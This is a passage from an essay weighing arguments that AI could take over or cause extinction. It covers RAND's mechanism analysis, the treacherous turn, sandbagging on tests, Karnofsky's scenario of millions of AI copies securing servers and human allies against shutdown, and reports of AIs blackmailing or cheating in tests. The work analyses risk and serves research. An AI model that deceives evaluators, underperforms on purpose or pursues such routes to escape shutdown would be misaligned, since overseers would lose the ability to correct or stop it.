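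The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. To reduce eight billion people to 5,000, an attack would have to kill all but one in 1.6 million. The team still judged near-total lethality achievable in principle. The main obstacle was that the AI would need to reach communities that had isolated themselves, after the people who ran its power stations and computers had died. The Sociable quotes the report as saying "we cannot rule out the possibility" that this is a likely extinction risk.

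The climate analysis came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary warming from carbon dioxide would leave somewhere habitable, if only near the poles. But industry can make far more potent greenhouse gases that last for centuries, and making the whole planet uninhabitable would take less of them than the amount of plastic the world produces each year. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It adds that AI's role is unclear, since the AI would have to organize manufacturing on that scale and hide it from everyone who monitors the atmosphere.

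From the three analyses, the team extracted four things an AI would need: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to operate without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions. Vermeer says that an AI without all four would fail, but that someone could plausibly build one that had them, perhaps by accident. Vermeer concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill us all. The team started a long way from this view and reached it by insisting on mechanisms.

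Vermeer still opposes shutting down AI development, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. Vermeer recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and funding research on AI safety. The first three would be worth doing even if no AI ever attacked anyone.

A month after the report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these risks, criticized it in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI should keep to three fields, and had in effect tried to predict the plans of a much smarter mind. The second objection is unfair, because RAND asked what an AI could do, not what it would do. The first is right about the reassuring results, which cover only the scenarios RAND examined. They may not even cover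 a combination of those scenarios, since the report says a capable attacker might use several methods together. The claim that an AI lacking any of the four abilities would fail is also based on only three examples, and a fourth might need something else.

The Observatory's better objection is that taking control requires much less than killing everyone. In May 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, or about 0.01 percent, and the country surrendered. The figure proves little, because the Dutch were also facing an invading army, and Britain lost a larger share of its people to bombing over the following year and fought on. But the general point holds, because an AI that kept people at work in the power stations would not need to survive without maintainers. That ability is one of RAND's four requirements, and it applies to extinction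 but might not apply to takeover.

Although the Observatory had criticized the view that a threat needs a stated mechanism, commenters on the post asked it for a concrete strategy that RAND had missed. The Observatory had outlined a few, such as hiring people with stolen money or manipulating people's beliefs through the media, but conceded that they were all speculative.

### The comparison with skeptical theism

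Suppose a critic shows that each proposed attack would fail, and a believer replies every time that a superintelligence would think of something else. Theologians have long dealt with arguments of this form. John Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares one of them with an argument by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made AI risk a subject of academic debate.

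The theological argument concerns the problem of evil. In one example, a fawn dies slowly in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Its suffering doesn't seem necessary for any greater good, so it probably isn't, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Skeptical theists reject the step from "doesn't seem necessary" to "probably isn't". They say we have no good reason to think the goods and evils we know of are representative of all that exist, so God may have reasons we can't see.

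Danaher finds the same move in Bostrom's reply to people who propose testing an AI in a sealed environment before releasing it. They say the AI is probably safe if it behaves well in many realistic tests. Bostrom answers that a hostile AI would have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, which he calls the treacherous turn. Like the theist, Bostrom appeals to our limits and to the abilities of a superior mind, though he does so to block an inference from apparent good rather than from apparent evil.

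Bostrom's argument is about hidden goals, and Danaher doesn't discuss unknown methods of attack, but the comparison carries over easily. The claim that experts can describe only a biased sample of possible attacks is very close to what the skeptical theist says about goods and evils. One important difference is that someone who argues that defenders block the routes they know about has given a reason for the bias, while the theist says only that we can't assume the sample is unbiased.

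Critics of skeptical theism reply that it has unacceptable consequences. If you find an injured child tied to a tree, you should obviously help, but a consistent skeptical theist would have to wonder whether the child's suffering serves some greater good. Others argue that a skeptical theist can't tell whether God is lying. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn has similar consequences, though only for our beliefs about AI. A hostile AI might hide its intelligence as well as its goals, so for all we know, a system we already use has made the turn and is waiting. Danaher's examples were Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson, the quiz-show computer.

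This leads to a paradox, because there are two opposite ways to respond. One is to say that an idea that makes us suspect Watson is absurd, and that we should give it up or revise it. Danaher compares the idea to David Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which is true but which everybody rightly ignores. The other is to accept the idea and conclude that Bostrom isn't nearly worried enough. We should then stop all AI research now and hope that no existing system has already turned against us. Even the apparent benefits of AI wouldn't reassure us, since we couldn't tell whether they were part of a longer plan.

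Danaher says that the debate needs to settle its "modal standard", meaning how good a reason someone must have before claiming that a superintelligence could or probably would do something, but does not choose between two responses. One is that the existing standard is absurdly low and gives far too much weight to scenarios that are merely possible. The other is that our sense of what is possible comes from the narrow range of things that beings like us can do, so we are not entitled to call the scenarios outlandish.

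The paradox is less severe than it looks, because the comparison with Hume doesn't quite work. Hume gave no reason to expect that the sun would fail to rise, but Bostrom does give a reason to expect tests to mislead, since the AI may know it is being tested and want to pass. We discount good behavior at job interviews for the same reason, without doubting everything we know about people. AI deception was also mostly a thought experiment when Danaher wrote, whereas Vermeer now mentions that developers have observed AI with a capacity for scheming.

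How much evidence the tests provide depends on how often a deceptive AI would give itself away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an AI is secretly hostile, and the AI then passes 100 tests that a friendly AI would certainly pass. If a hostile AI would also pass every test, the chance stays at 10 percent. If a hostile AI would give itself away in 2 percent of tests, independently each time, it would pass all 100 only about 13 percent of the time, and the chance that this AI is hostile falls to about 1.5 percent.

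If a hidden ability could explain any result, then no result can count for or against the fear that a superintelligence has it. Even a perfect record would be a sign of neither cunning nor safety. This suggests that it is reasonable to expect anyone who says a superintelligence might be concealing something to explain why the evidence would look the same if it were, and what evidence would look different.

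### The charge of unfalsifiability

Mechanize, an AI company, makes a blunter version of this complaint in an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which a critic signing as S.K. reposted with replies between the paragraphs. Mechanize accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that would fit any observation. Millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly talk is weak evidence because developers trained the systems to produce it.

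Mechanize objects that one could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous, but might also have other motives, including poisoning everyone. Without specific evidence of murderous intent, we rightly ignore the possibility of poison. Mechanize asks Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, so that people can test it before it is too late. It doesn't demand that they produce a hostile superintelligence.

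This is a fair request. S.K. answers that no current AI could survive on its own or take over, so an attempt would gain it nothing and we should not expect to see one. That is a good reason not to be reassured by the lack of attempts, but it also means the theory can't be tested until the disaster happens.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from existing systems, including an AI that resorted to blackmail in a test, one that cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They say this is what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Mechanize replies that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are thoroughly human. That may be true, but humans have done almost everything, so "human drives" can explain at least as much behavior as "alien drives" can. Human drives wouldn't be reassuring either, since, as S.K. points out, making AIs safe might then be no easier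 than keeping people from becoming Nazis.

Most of this exchange is about what AIs want, but the charge also applies, in a different way, to the claim that an AI could find a route to takeover. A list of failed attacks can't refute that claim, just as a list of failed treatments can't refute "there is a cure for this cancer", which nobody regards as an empty statement. Researchers become more or less confident in it as they learn about the cancer and about treatments that worked on similar ones. The claim about AI becomes empty only if the person making it says nothing they might learn would change their confidence.

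### Speculative risks and established ones

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet, distinguish AI takeover from dangers such as nuclear war more carefully. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes at length, they call a risk speculative if we don't know whether its true level is zero and further research could tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and astronomers settled the question by taking more measurements of its path. Narayanan and Kapoor say nuclear war is different because its probability mostly reflects the unpredictability of events, which more observation won't reduce much. They describe catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues the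 wrong goals with disastrous results, as by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects to putting numbers on existential risks from AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of similar cases, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. AI takeover has neither a set of similar cases nor an exact model, so a probability is just somebody's opinion, and the opinions differ by orders of magnitude. The essay remarks that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion. But it grants that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act.

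The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and expects AI to advance very fast, thinks the distinction between nuclear war and AI takeover doesn't hold up. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well. A quarter of those on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of one before 2050 at 16 percent or less, another quarter put it at 40 percent or more, and two groups of skilled forecasters have differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone who knew the future would give either event a probability of 0 or 100 percent. Everyone else has to use judgment in both cases, though AI takeover is harder to judge.

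The Project adds that even if the distinction made sense, ignoring speculative risks would be dangerous. In early March 2020, some people extrapolated the growth in coronavirus cases and expected a pandemic. Others said that this relied on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily outside China, and that bad scenarios are usually less likely than they look. The skeptics were wrong. The Project concedes that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, but argues that being very uncertain about a danger doesn't justify acting as if one were certain of safety.

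I would not want to defend neglect with the asteroid example in any case.

YR4 was speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and astronomers responded by measuring its path until they knew whether it would hit Earth. By that precedent, if AI takeover is speculative, that is a reason to fund research on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendation is milder than the alien comparison suggests. A reader commenting at AI Snake Oil, the earlier name of their newsletter, quoted them as favoring policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but added that if nobody can estimate the risk, we can't be confident that restricting AI would make things worse.

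The coronavirus example has its own weakness, which is that the mechanism was already known. In March 2020 people understood how respiratory viruses spread, and there had been pandemics before, but they disagreed about the numbers. The example supports acting on a known mechanism before the numbers are known, which most defenders of the mechanism view could accept. It doesn't show what to do about a danger whose mechanism nobody can state.

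### Whether "an unknown way" proves too much

If "it could find a way we haven't thought of" were enough to establish a threat, many ordinary people and companies would count as threats. A coworker who brings in cookies might know an undetectable poison. Microsoft's many clever employees might together think of a way to take over the world. Mechanize uses Microsoft to make a different point, that there is a wide range between a helpless agent and an unstoppable one, but the example also applies here, because Microsoft would be hard to shut down and yet hardly anyone fears that it will conquer humanity by unknown means.

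One can also appeal to the unknown to argue against takeover. Perhaps humanity will find a defense that nobody has thought of, or the AI will discover an unknown reason to leave us alone. Anyone who takes unknown attacks seriously but dismisses these possibilities needs to explain why.

The best explanation is a gap in ability, which we can measure without knowing how the stronger side would win. We can predict from Stockfish's rating that it will beat an amateur, but not how. Microsoft has no comparable lead over everybody else. The AI Futures Project borrows an example from the computer scientist James Mickens, who joked that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals but nothing will protect you from Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. You don't need to know what Mossad would do to take this seriously, because it has resources and a record that ordinary criminals lack.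 The Project concludes that it is sensible to avoid having Mossad as an enemy.

A simple model shows how a gap breaks the symmetry between attack and defense. Suppose each side finds decisive surprises at random, the attacker at an average rate of *a* per year and the defenders at *b*, and the first side to find one wins. The attacker's chance of winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A company that searches 1 percent as fast as the rest of the world has about a 1 percent chance. An AI that searches ten times as fast as all its opponents combined has a 91 percent chance. If hiding or a lack of laboratories slows its search to a tenth of that speed, its chance drops to 50 percent.

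The model assumes that both sides have a decisive surprise to find. If the attacker has none, as in tic-tac-toe, the gap gives it no advantage. The model also treats the defenders' rate of discovery as fixed, although they may have capable AIs working for them. An account of the contest is therefore still needed, but a measured gap explains why one might fear a superintelligence more than Microsoft.

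It also gives the two sides something they can test. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that chance limits how well anyone can do at these tasks, and that people are already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to lie at the human level, since human forecasters have improved a good deal since the 1980s. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, counts the predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that have already failed or soon will. Nobody has to name an attack route to settle this disagreement. The answer matters because an AI that could persuade people far better than any human would be closer to meeting one of RAND's four requirements.

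High scores on such tests are more trustworthy than low ones, because an AI can fail on purpose but can't solve a problem beyond its ability unless it cheats. Bostrom, whom Danaher quotes, warns that a hostile AI might "deliberately flunk some of the harder tests". Anyone whose argument relies on a measured gap therefore has to say beforehand which results would show that the gap is small, and which signs would distinguish an AI that is holding back from one doing its best. Otherwise any low score could be evidence of hidden strength, and we would again have grounds to suspect Watson.

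## The view that skeptics should be met with routes they already accept

Someone trying to convince a skeptic can leave hidden abilities out of the argument to avoid a dispute over them. Yudkowsky and Soares do this in their book, just before the story of Sable. They imagine an Aztec soldier who sees a big ship approaching and hears that the people aboard have sticks that kill whoever they are pointed at. This is true, but the soldier has no reason to believe it. A friend trying to raise the alarm might do better to point out how many warriors a ship that size could hold. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore "pretend that nobody in the big boats is allowed to have magic sticks", and try to tell a story that would not offend a modern version of the soldier.

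We can call this the skeptical-audience method. It means using only premises and routes that a doubtful listener already accepts when arguing that something is possible.

### How the method works

The arguer first finds out what the listener already accepts. Most people accept that criminals break into company computers, that con artists fool careful people, and that anyone with money can hire people without meeting them. Many of the same people reject scenarios that involve microscopic factories or hypnotic speech. The arguer then describes a route to takeover that uses only methods the listener accepts, and explains that an AI could do at least this much, even if it would actually do something else.

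When the listener refutes a step, the arguer asks whether the conclusion needed it. Suppose an AI steals from a bank in the story, and the listener replies, correctly, that the bank would notice. If the AI only needed money, it could have earned some instead, which the listener probably accepts. But if the step was necessary and the listener accepts nothing that could replace it, the argument has failed for that listener. If the arguer then replies that the AI would think of something, they have gone back to the view that the attack need not be one we understand, which may be right but which the listener has not accepted.

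The result is a lower-bound argument, which works because extra abilities give an attacker more options without taking any away. A burglar who can get in with a ladder can still get in if he also knows how to pick locks. An arguer can therefore safely concede limits on the AI that they do not believe in. Yudkowsky and Soares think a real superintelligence might well have the equivalent of magic sticks, but leaving them out only makes their case harder to prove. If they instead assumed an ability they doubted because the listener had seen it in a film, they might persuade the listener but would give no reason to think the conclusion true.

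The bound holds only while the defense stays the same. A world that can build a stronger AI may also have stronger defenders, so an argument that humanity would lose to AIs of human ability today does not automatically apply to a superintelligence in ten years.

Establishing a minimum for what an attacker could do doesn't necessarily make takeover likely. If E means that all of the argument's premises are true, including the premise that the AIs attack, then the probability of takeover is at least P(E) × P(success given E). A listener who gives the premises a 20 percent chance, and success a 50 percent chance if they are true, should give takeover at least a 10 percent chance. If the premises have only a 1 percent chance and the chance of success stays the same, the minimum is half a percent.

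A 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman is a good example of this approach. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, describes how Feynman estimated the smallest space that could hold the contents of all the world's books. He put the total at about 10^15 bits and allowed 100 atoms per bit, which gave a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. Anyone who found this absurd had to account for DNA, which uses about 50 atoms per bit. Feynman's audience already believed in cells, so the estimate did not depend on any new technology.

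Engineers still cannot match the density of Feynman's cube. By the supplement's figures, the storage element in a two-terabyte memory card is 0.6 millimeters on a side and holds one fifty-seventh as much as the cube would, so the cube would be about 6,000 times as dense. According to the supplement, something can be physically possible even if engineers cannot make it. A lower bound taken from nature therefore doesn't show how soon anyone, human or AI, could match it.

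### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

The clearest use of the method is a Cold Takes essay in which Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that AIs have joined forces against humanity. Other writers had relied on what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers", such as quickly inventing weapons that could overpower every army. Karnofsky finds those arguments reasonable but thinks the danger does not depend on them. He assumes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more.

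The argument depends on the fact that creating an AI through training takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, 10^30 operations would run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years. Whoever trained the AI could therefore use the same amount of computing power to run some 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and would equal between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

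Both inputs come from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the human brain. Karnofsky picked values that fit an arrival around 2036, which in 2022 seemed early, and says that the report's central assumptions or a later date would give more copies. The first 300 million copies could also add to their number by earning money to rent more computers and by researching how to run more copies on the same ones.

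People could still switch the computers off. Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well until they have a good chance of winning, just as people who hate their government usually avoid a hopeless revolt. They would then need property where nobody could shut them down. They might recruit human allies with lies, threats or honest promises, and have them rent buildings and servers. Or they might use a company's own servers while appearing to do the company's work. Such a base could grow until attacking it was as unattractive as attacking a small, well-armed country.

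Keeping the number of AIs low would not clearly help. Karnofsky borrows an image from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If the world is full of computers that could run AIs but don't, a single escaped AI could rent some of them through human allies, copy itself onto them, and earn the money to rent more.

People already do almost everything listed here. They rent servers, bribe officials, hide fraud from their employers and start rebellions. A skeptic can check each of these, unlike the claim that an AI would find a way.

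Still, that remark applies again at the step that matters most. Karnofsky grants that people could unplug the servers, but writes that AIs in such numbers could probably "find some way to achieve security from human shutdown". He gives examples in the essay's appendix, but calls them speculative and tells readers not to count on any particular way of stopping the AIs. A skeptic could accept the argument up to this point, including that the AIs would be numerous and skilled, and still doubt that they could hide a headquarters from governments looking for one. The examples are plausible, but they would benefit more than any other part of the argument from the kind of checking RAND gave to nuclear war.

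### The estimate in 2026

The number of copies that can run at once is the speed of the available hardware divided by the speed each copy needs. Karnofsky's figure assumes hardware that can complete a training run of 10^30 operations, and no one has that much hardware yet. A million chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations per second, would take about 32 years to finish such a run.

If a human-level AI arrives well before 2036, as many people at AI companies now expect, it will have taken far less computing to train, and the developer will be able to run fewer copies. Suppose the developer owns those million chips, a reasonable round number for a very large computing site today. Together they perform 10^21 operations per second, enough to run 10 million copies at 10^14 each. That is about 3 percent of Karnofsky's figure. It is still dozens of times the staff of Google, but no longer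 comparable to the world's population. Any larger number has to come from the later steps, in which the AIs acquire more hardware or learn to use it better.

The assumption that a human-level mind would run on 10^14 operations per second is a guess, though not a strange one. In Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), the blogger José Luis Ricón estimates that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, uses 350 billion operations to produce one token, or fragment of a word. At that rate, 10^14 operations per second would produce about 285 tokens per second, much faster than anyone can type. An AI that could do a person's job might need more computation, because it might require a larger model or long stretches of reasoning before each action.

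Ricón objects that the estimate ignores memory. A chip can run a model quickly only if the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are loaded into it. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, and the 1,024 chips that supposedly trained it had 32 gigabytes each. Ricón estimates that those chips could run 125,000 copies if only processing speed mattered, but their memory could hold only about 90. Ricón would multiply that by 100 to allow for future improvements, which still falls far short of hundreds of millions.

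This correction goes too far, because agents don't each need their own set of weights. One loaded set can process many conversations at once, which is how companies serve chatbots to millions of people. Each conversation still needs some memory for its own recent text, so the true number for GPT-3 is between 90 and 125,000. For the AI in Karnofsky's argument, 10 million copies on a million chips is therefore closer to a maximum than to an average.

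Ricón accepts the conclusion anyway. On this view, the number of agents makes little difference as long as there is one well-organized mass of computing power with at least human intelligence. Ricón suggests dropping Karnofsky's clause about a population as large as humanity's and relying on speed, memory and planning. This fits the method, which tells an arguer to ask whether the conclusion needs a refuted step. But the change requires a new concession, since a listener who granted AIs of merely human ability did not grant a mind that thinks 100 times faster. In 2026 many listeners would grant the speed, having watched a chatbot write, but superior planning is more to ask of them.

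Neither version establishes that the AIs would work together. Karnofsky assumes coordination in his opening supposition, and answers the hope for a balance of power by saying that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. That is true only if the AIs are all on one side. Several rival companies and countries now run different models. If half of the AIs fought for humanity, the totals would be little help in predicting who would win. A skeptic can accept every figure in the essay and still object here, and only evidence about how AIs behave can answer that objection.

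### Leaving out what sounds like science fiction

Ricón's own case starts from the complaint that many readers reject AI risk because the usual scenarios contain things they find preposterous, and because checking those things would take more work than they think the subject deserves. Ricón expects that most people would rather keep thinking AI risk is fake than read a technical book on nanotechnology.

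So Ricón concedes the limits on AI that such a reader might want. In the essay's scenario, advanced nanotechnology is impossible beyond what living cells already do. No scientific discovery radically strengthens the AI, and its weapons would look familiar to today's engineers. It cannot rapidly redesign itself to be far cleverer, and it manipulates people no better than the most skilled human con artist. It still has fast reactions, perfect memory of all public information, and an ability to make plans too complicated for people to work out in time. Ricón also assumes that safety research has failed and that somebody gave the AI a harmful goal, so that the essay can deal only with the AI's powers.

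Ricón illustrates these powers by asking the reader to imagine Google without its ordinary problems. The employees share thoughts directly, forget nothing and think 100 times faster than other people. There are no meetings, office politics or whistleblowers. Ricón thinks this company could endanger humanity given enough time. In one sketch from the essay, an AI poses as a reclusive engineer with an inheritance, founds a firm that builds robots, and hires a representative to do whatever requires a body. Employees who never meet the founder notice nothing odd until the factory can run without them.

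In the same essay, Ricón notes that the story could fail because, without nanotechnology, the AI needs either human cooperation or many general-purpose robots. Ricón is not sure that anyone could design good robots without trial and error and experts on site. This is a serious gap, since the AI would need the robots to become independent of people. Ricón still considers this scenario without nanotechnology more likely than a sudden leap to microscopic machines, and so treats it as a real possibility as well as a teaching device.

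Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar concession for the opposite reason. They think a superintelligence probably would develop something at least as powerful as nanotechnology, after which humanity "just loses". But If Anyone Builds It explains that its story deliberately does not assume a general ability to build things atom by atom, because the AI could win without it. On their account, showing that such machines are impossible, or would take decades to invent, would not undermine the conclusion. That depends on whether the rest of the story works without them, and Kraus's objections about secrecy and security apply to the rest.

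An argument can fail to reach skeptics when the arguer decides what counts as a minimum, as an earlier attempt by Yudkowsky shows. In 2022 Yudkowsky offered a "lower-bound model" of how an AI could kill everyone, in which the AI tricks someone into mixing proteins that form a first microscopic factory. Yudkowsky considered this conservative because published calculations suggested that such machines could exist. Ricón remarks that the model would sound preposterous to many people, and *Contra EY*, a reply on the same forum, treated it as the claim to refute. The model may have been a lower bound by Yudkowsky's own standards, but it gave readers who rejected the chemistry no reason to accept its conclusion.

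However, one fact can sometimes change what an audience accepts. In a mock quiz show in the book, a skeptic says a superintelligence obviously couldn't work out a computer's secret key by pointing a video camera at the computer's power light. A second contestant, who knows computer security, gives it a 10 percent chance. Human researchers have already recovered a key from a phone in roughly this way, though the phone had to use the key continuously for about an hour. After hearing this, a reasonable skeptic should accept that this general kind of attack is possible. The skeptic has no similar reason to accept "reasoning illusions", the book's name for possible tricks that would make anyone commit a particular error in thought, because nobody has demonstrated one.

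Ricón draws the line in nearly the same place. Ricón argues that the air-conditioner example works only where people don't know the relevant physics, and that we roughly know the laws of physics. Surprises remain likely in software. In 2021 security researchers found an attack that took over phones by building a small working computer out of the instructions for decoding an image. Nobody had expected it, but the experts who examined it could follow how it worked, so the route was unlisted rather than undiscovered.

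### Asking an earlier century

Writers on AI also use an imagined audience for the opposite purpose, to show that a skeptic's standards are too strict. They imagine truthfully describing an existing technology to well-informed people of an earlier century, and ask whether those people's objections would have been sound. If the best objections would have been reasonable but wrong, similar objections to a future technology deserve less trust.

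In a 1964 BBC program, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke said that if a prophet could describe the future exactly, "his predictions would sound so absurd" that nobody would take them seriously. Flashbak's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts The World In 2100* reprints the passage. One of Clarke's favorite examples was Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom and made fun of people who expected to harness its energy. Clarke notes in an essay reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) that the first nuclear chain reaction began five years after Rutherford's death.

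Admiral William Leahy made a similar mistake even later. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) reports in *ASI existential risk* that Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives."

The test is most useful for finding out what an objection relies on. If someone had told a good chemist in 1850 that a few kilograms of metal could destroy a city, the chemist would have replied, correctly, that no chemical reaction releases so much energy. Splitting uranium atoms releases about 20 million times as much energy per kilogram as exploding TNT, but it isn't a chemical reaction. The objection failed because the chemist assumed that the energy had to come from chemistry. The same chemist would have rejected a machine that ran forever without fuel because energy cannot come from nothing,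 and that objection is still correct today. So it makes sense to ask modern skeptics which of these two objections theirs resembles. Objections that something has never been done have a much worse record than objections that it would break a thoroughly tested law.

The test, though, is almost worthless as evidence of how often skeptics are wrong. People who use it pick technologies they already know worked, so the skeptics in their examples are always wrong. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Shape of the Future*, Clarke expected the rocket to become obsolete as the basic vehicle for space flight because rockets were complicated, inefficient, expensive, noisy and unsafe. A reader who doubted this would have been right so far, but people who use the test would never include that forecast among their examples.

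A hypothetical example shows how much the selection matters. Suppose people make 1,000 bold predictions and 20 come true. Experts at the time reject 15 of those 20, and 950 of the 980 that fail. Someone who studies only the successes will find that the experts were wrong about 75 percent of them. But only 15 of the 965 predictions the experts rejected came true, or about 1.6 percent, and this is the relevant rate for someone who has just heard experts reject a prediction.

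A fairer test would use predictions collected before the results were known. Times Higher Education's *Galactic gadgetry* (1995) describes a suitable source, a series of booklets about the future that the publisher Kegan Paul commissioned from leading experts in the 1920s. The experts wrongly predicted flying boats with 20 engines that would cross the oceans at up to 100 miles per hour, and they ruled out atomic energy and sound films, both of which soon arrived. Scoring the whole series would give an error rate for each kind of mistake, which the story about Rutherford cannot do.

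*Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, a skeptical forum post, turns the thought experiment around to ask whether superior knowledge would be enough to win. It imagines sending 100 of the world's best scientists and military strategists back to ancient Rome. Even if each had a machine gun, the post argues, the Romans would adapt and the visitors would run out of ammunition, because modern technology depends on a modern civilization. This is a good argument against the view that knowledge alone is enough, but it is less effective against Karnofsky, whose AIs number in the millions, operate in a modern economy and recruit allies. The visitors would also do better to offer their skills to an ambitious general than to fight the Romans themselves.

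### Between a specific story and "it would find a way"

*We will be around in 30 years* objects both to specific accounts of AI takeover and to the general claim that an AI would find a way. The skeptic who wrote it has yet to see a believable account of how an AI would kill everyone with nanobots or biotechnology, and calls the claim that an AI can come up with plans that you can't "technically true but also a cheap argument" that works for almost anything. A commenter answered that a task isn't impossible merely because nobody has described concretely how to do it. That is correct, but it gives the skeptic no reason to think this particular task is possible. A route built from steps the skeptic already accepts is meant to supply that reason, because it is specific enough to check and ordinary enough to believe.

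Such a route may seem too ordinary to be about AI. Nielsen argues in an earlier essay, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), that any path to extinction we can describe in detail doesn't, by definition, require superhuman intelligence. This overstates the problem, since describing a plan is easier than carrying it out. Anyone can describe how to beat Stockfish, by looking further ahead than it does, but that doesn't mean they can do it. Likewise, people could think of every step in Karnofsky's scenario, but the scenario depends on millions of skilled workers who share one secret aim and can copy themselves, which humans have never had.

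The listener may also mistake the example for the whole case. The usual story has an AI escape human control, and Nielsen has found that people who don't believe it often dismiss every other danger from superintelligence too, including that of humans using one to make terrible weapons. Defenders of the method answer that the arguer should say, both before and after the story, that it describes only the minimum. Yudkowsky and Soares do give this warning beforehand, at length, and Nielsen introduces a scenario about a doomsday cult by saying that it isn't meant to convince anyone. Such warnings are honest, but a vivid plot is easier to remember than the paragraph before it. Psychologists have run experiments on how scenarios affect belief, and their results are a better guide to a story's effect than the arguer's good intentions.

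Offering several unrelated routes should work better than a warning, because a skeptic who refutes one still has to answer the others. But it also makes the argument longer and gives a hostile reader more weak steps to attack.

A specific example can also prompt people to defend only against that example. If every talk on AI risk features a careless biology laboratory, a government may tighten the rules for laboratories and assume the problem is solved. Ricón would reply that the rules are worth having, and that an AI's odds of winning are not fixed. Better protection for the few companies that own most of the world's computing power would hamper any AI that needed to copy itself, whatever its plan. Ivan Vendrov, who reviewed Ricón's draft, compared the idea to preventing accidents with self-driving cars by building taller highway barriers, when it would surely be cheaper to make the cars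 safe. Ricón agreed that making AI safe would be better in general, but thought that criminals and power-hungry governments might run unsafe AIs even if others had learned to make safe ones.

The most serious drawback is that a convincing scenario might help someone carry it out. Nielsen gives the example of an antimatter bomb. Clear, checkable instructions for building one cheaply would be a far better argument for existential risk than the remark that a superintelligence might discover some, but they would also create the risk. Each added detail makes a scenario a little more convincing and a little more dangerous. Nielsen sympathizes with an investor who complained that the doomers never explain in convincing detail how things will go wrong, but calls their vagueness "something to celebrate and preserve".

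Something similar has happened at least twice. The nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor told the author John McPhee about a method of building a bomb that was "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". Taylor gave no instructions, but by Nielsen's account the published remark prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. In the other case, a group convened by the World Health Organization concluded in 2015 that scientists could now recreate the smallpox virus, but committees kept debating whether this was really possible. Nintil quotes a researcher named Evans, who rebuilt the related horsepox virus partly to end the argument, and so proved to everyone, not only the skeptics, that it could be done.

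Defenders of the method can reply that a good minimum rarely needs a new weapon. Karnofsky's argument rests on the number of AIs and their ability to find allies, and publishing it teaches an attacker almost nothing. Nielsen's own solution is to ask first whether the laws of physics allow a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy way to destroy the world, and then whether a superintelligence would be likely to find it. People can discuss both questions without having a recipe.

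This makes the public debate safer but less conclusive. If careful authors publish only the scenarios that are harmless to publish, those will tend to be weaker than the best ones known, so a critic could refute them all without refuting the strongest. But if an author claims to have a stronger scenario and declines to show it, readers have little reason to change their minds unless someone independent has examined it in private and reported on it.

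## Do attackers win through what defenders do not understand?

The view that an AI's attack need not be one we understand implies that clever attackers do best where defenders know least. If so, past attackers should often have won by exploiting something defenders did not understand. Computer security is a good place to check, because break-ins are frequent and many victims report them. It also provides the strongest example supporting this prediction.

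### What the proofs left out

A side-channel attack recovers a secret from the physical behavior of the device that uses it, such as how long a computation takes or how much power it draws. Cryptographers often prove a system secure by showing that anyone who broke it could also solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The proof typically assumes an attacker who sees only the messages going in and out. It is correct about that attacker, but it doesn't cover one who can also measure the device's timing or power use.

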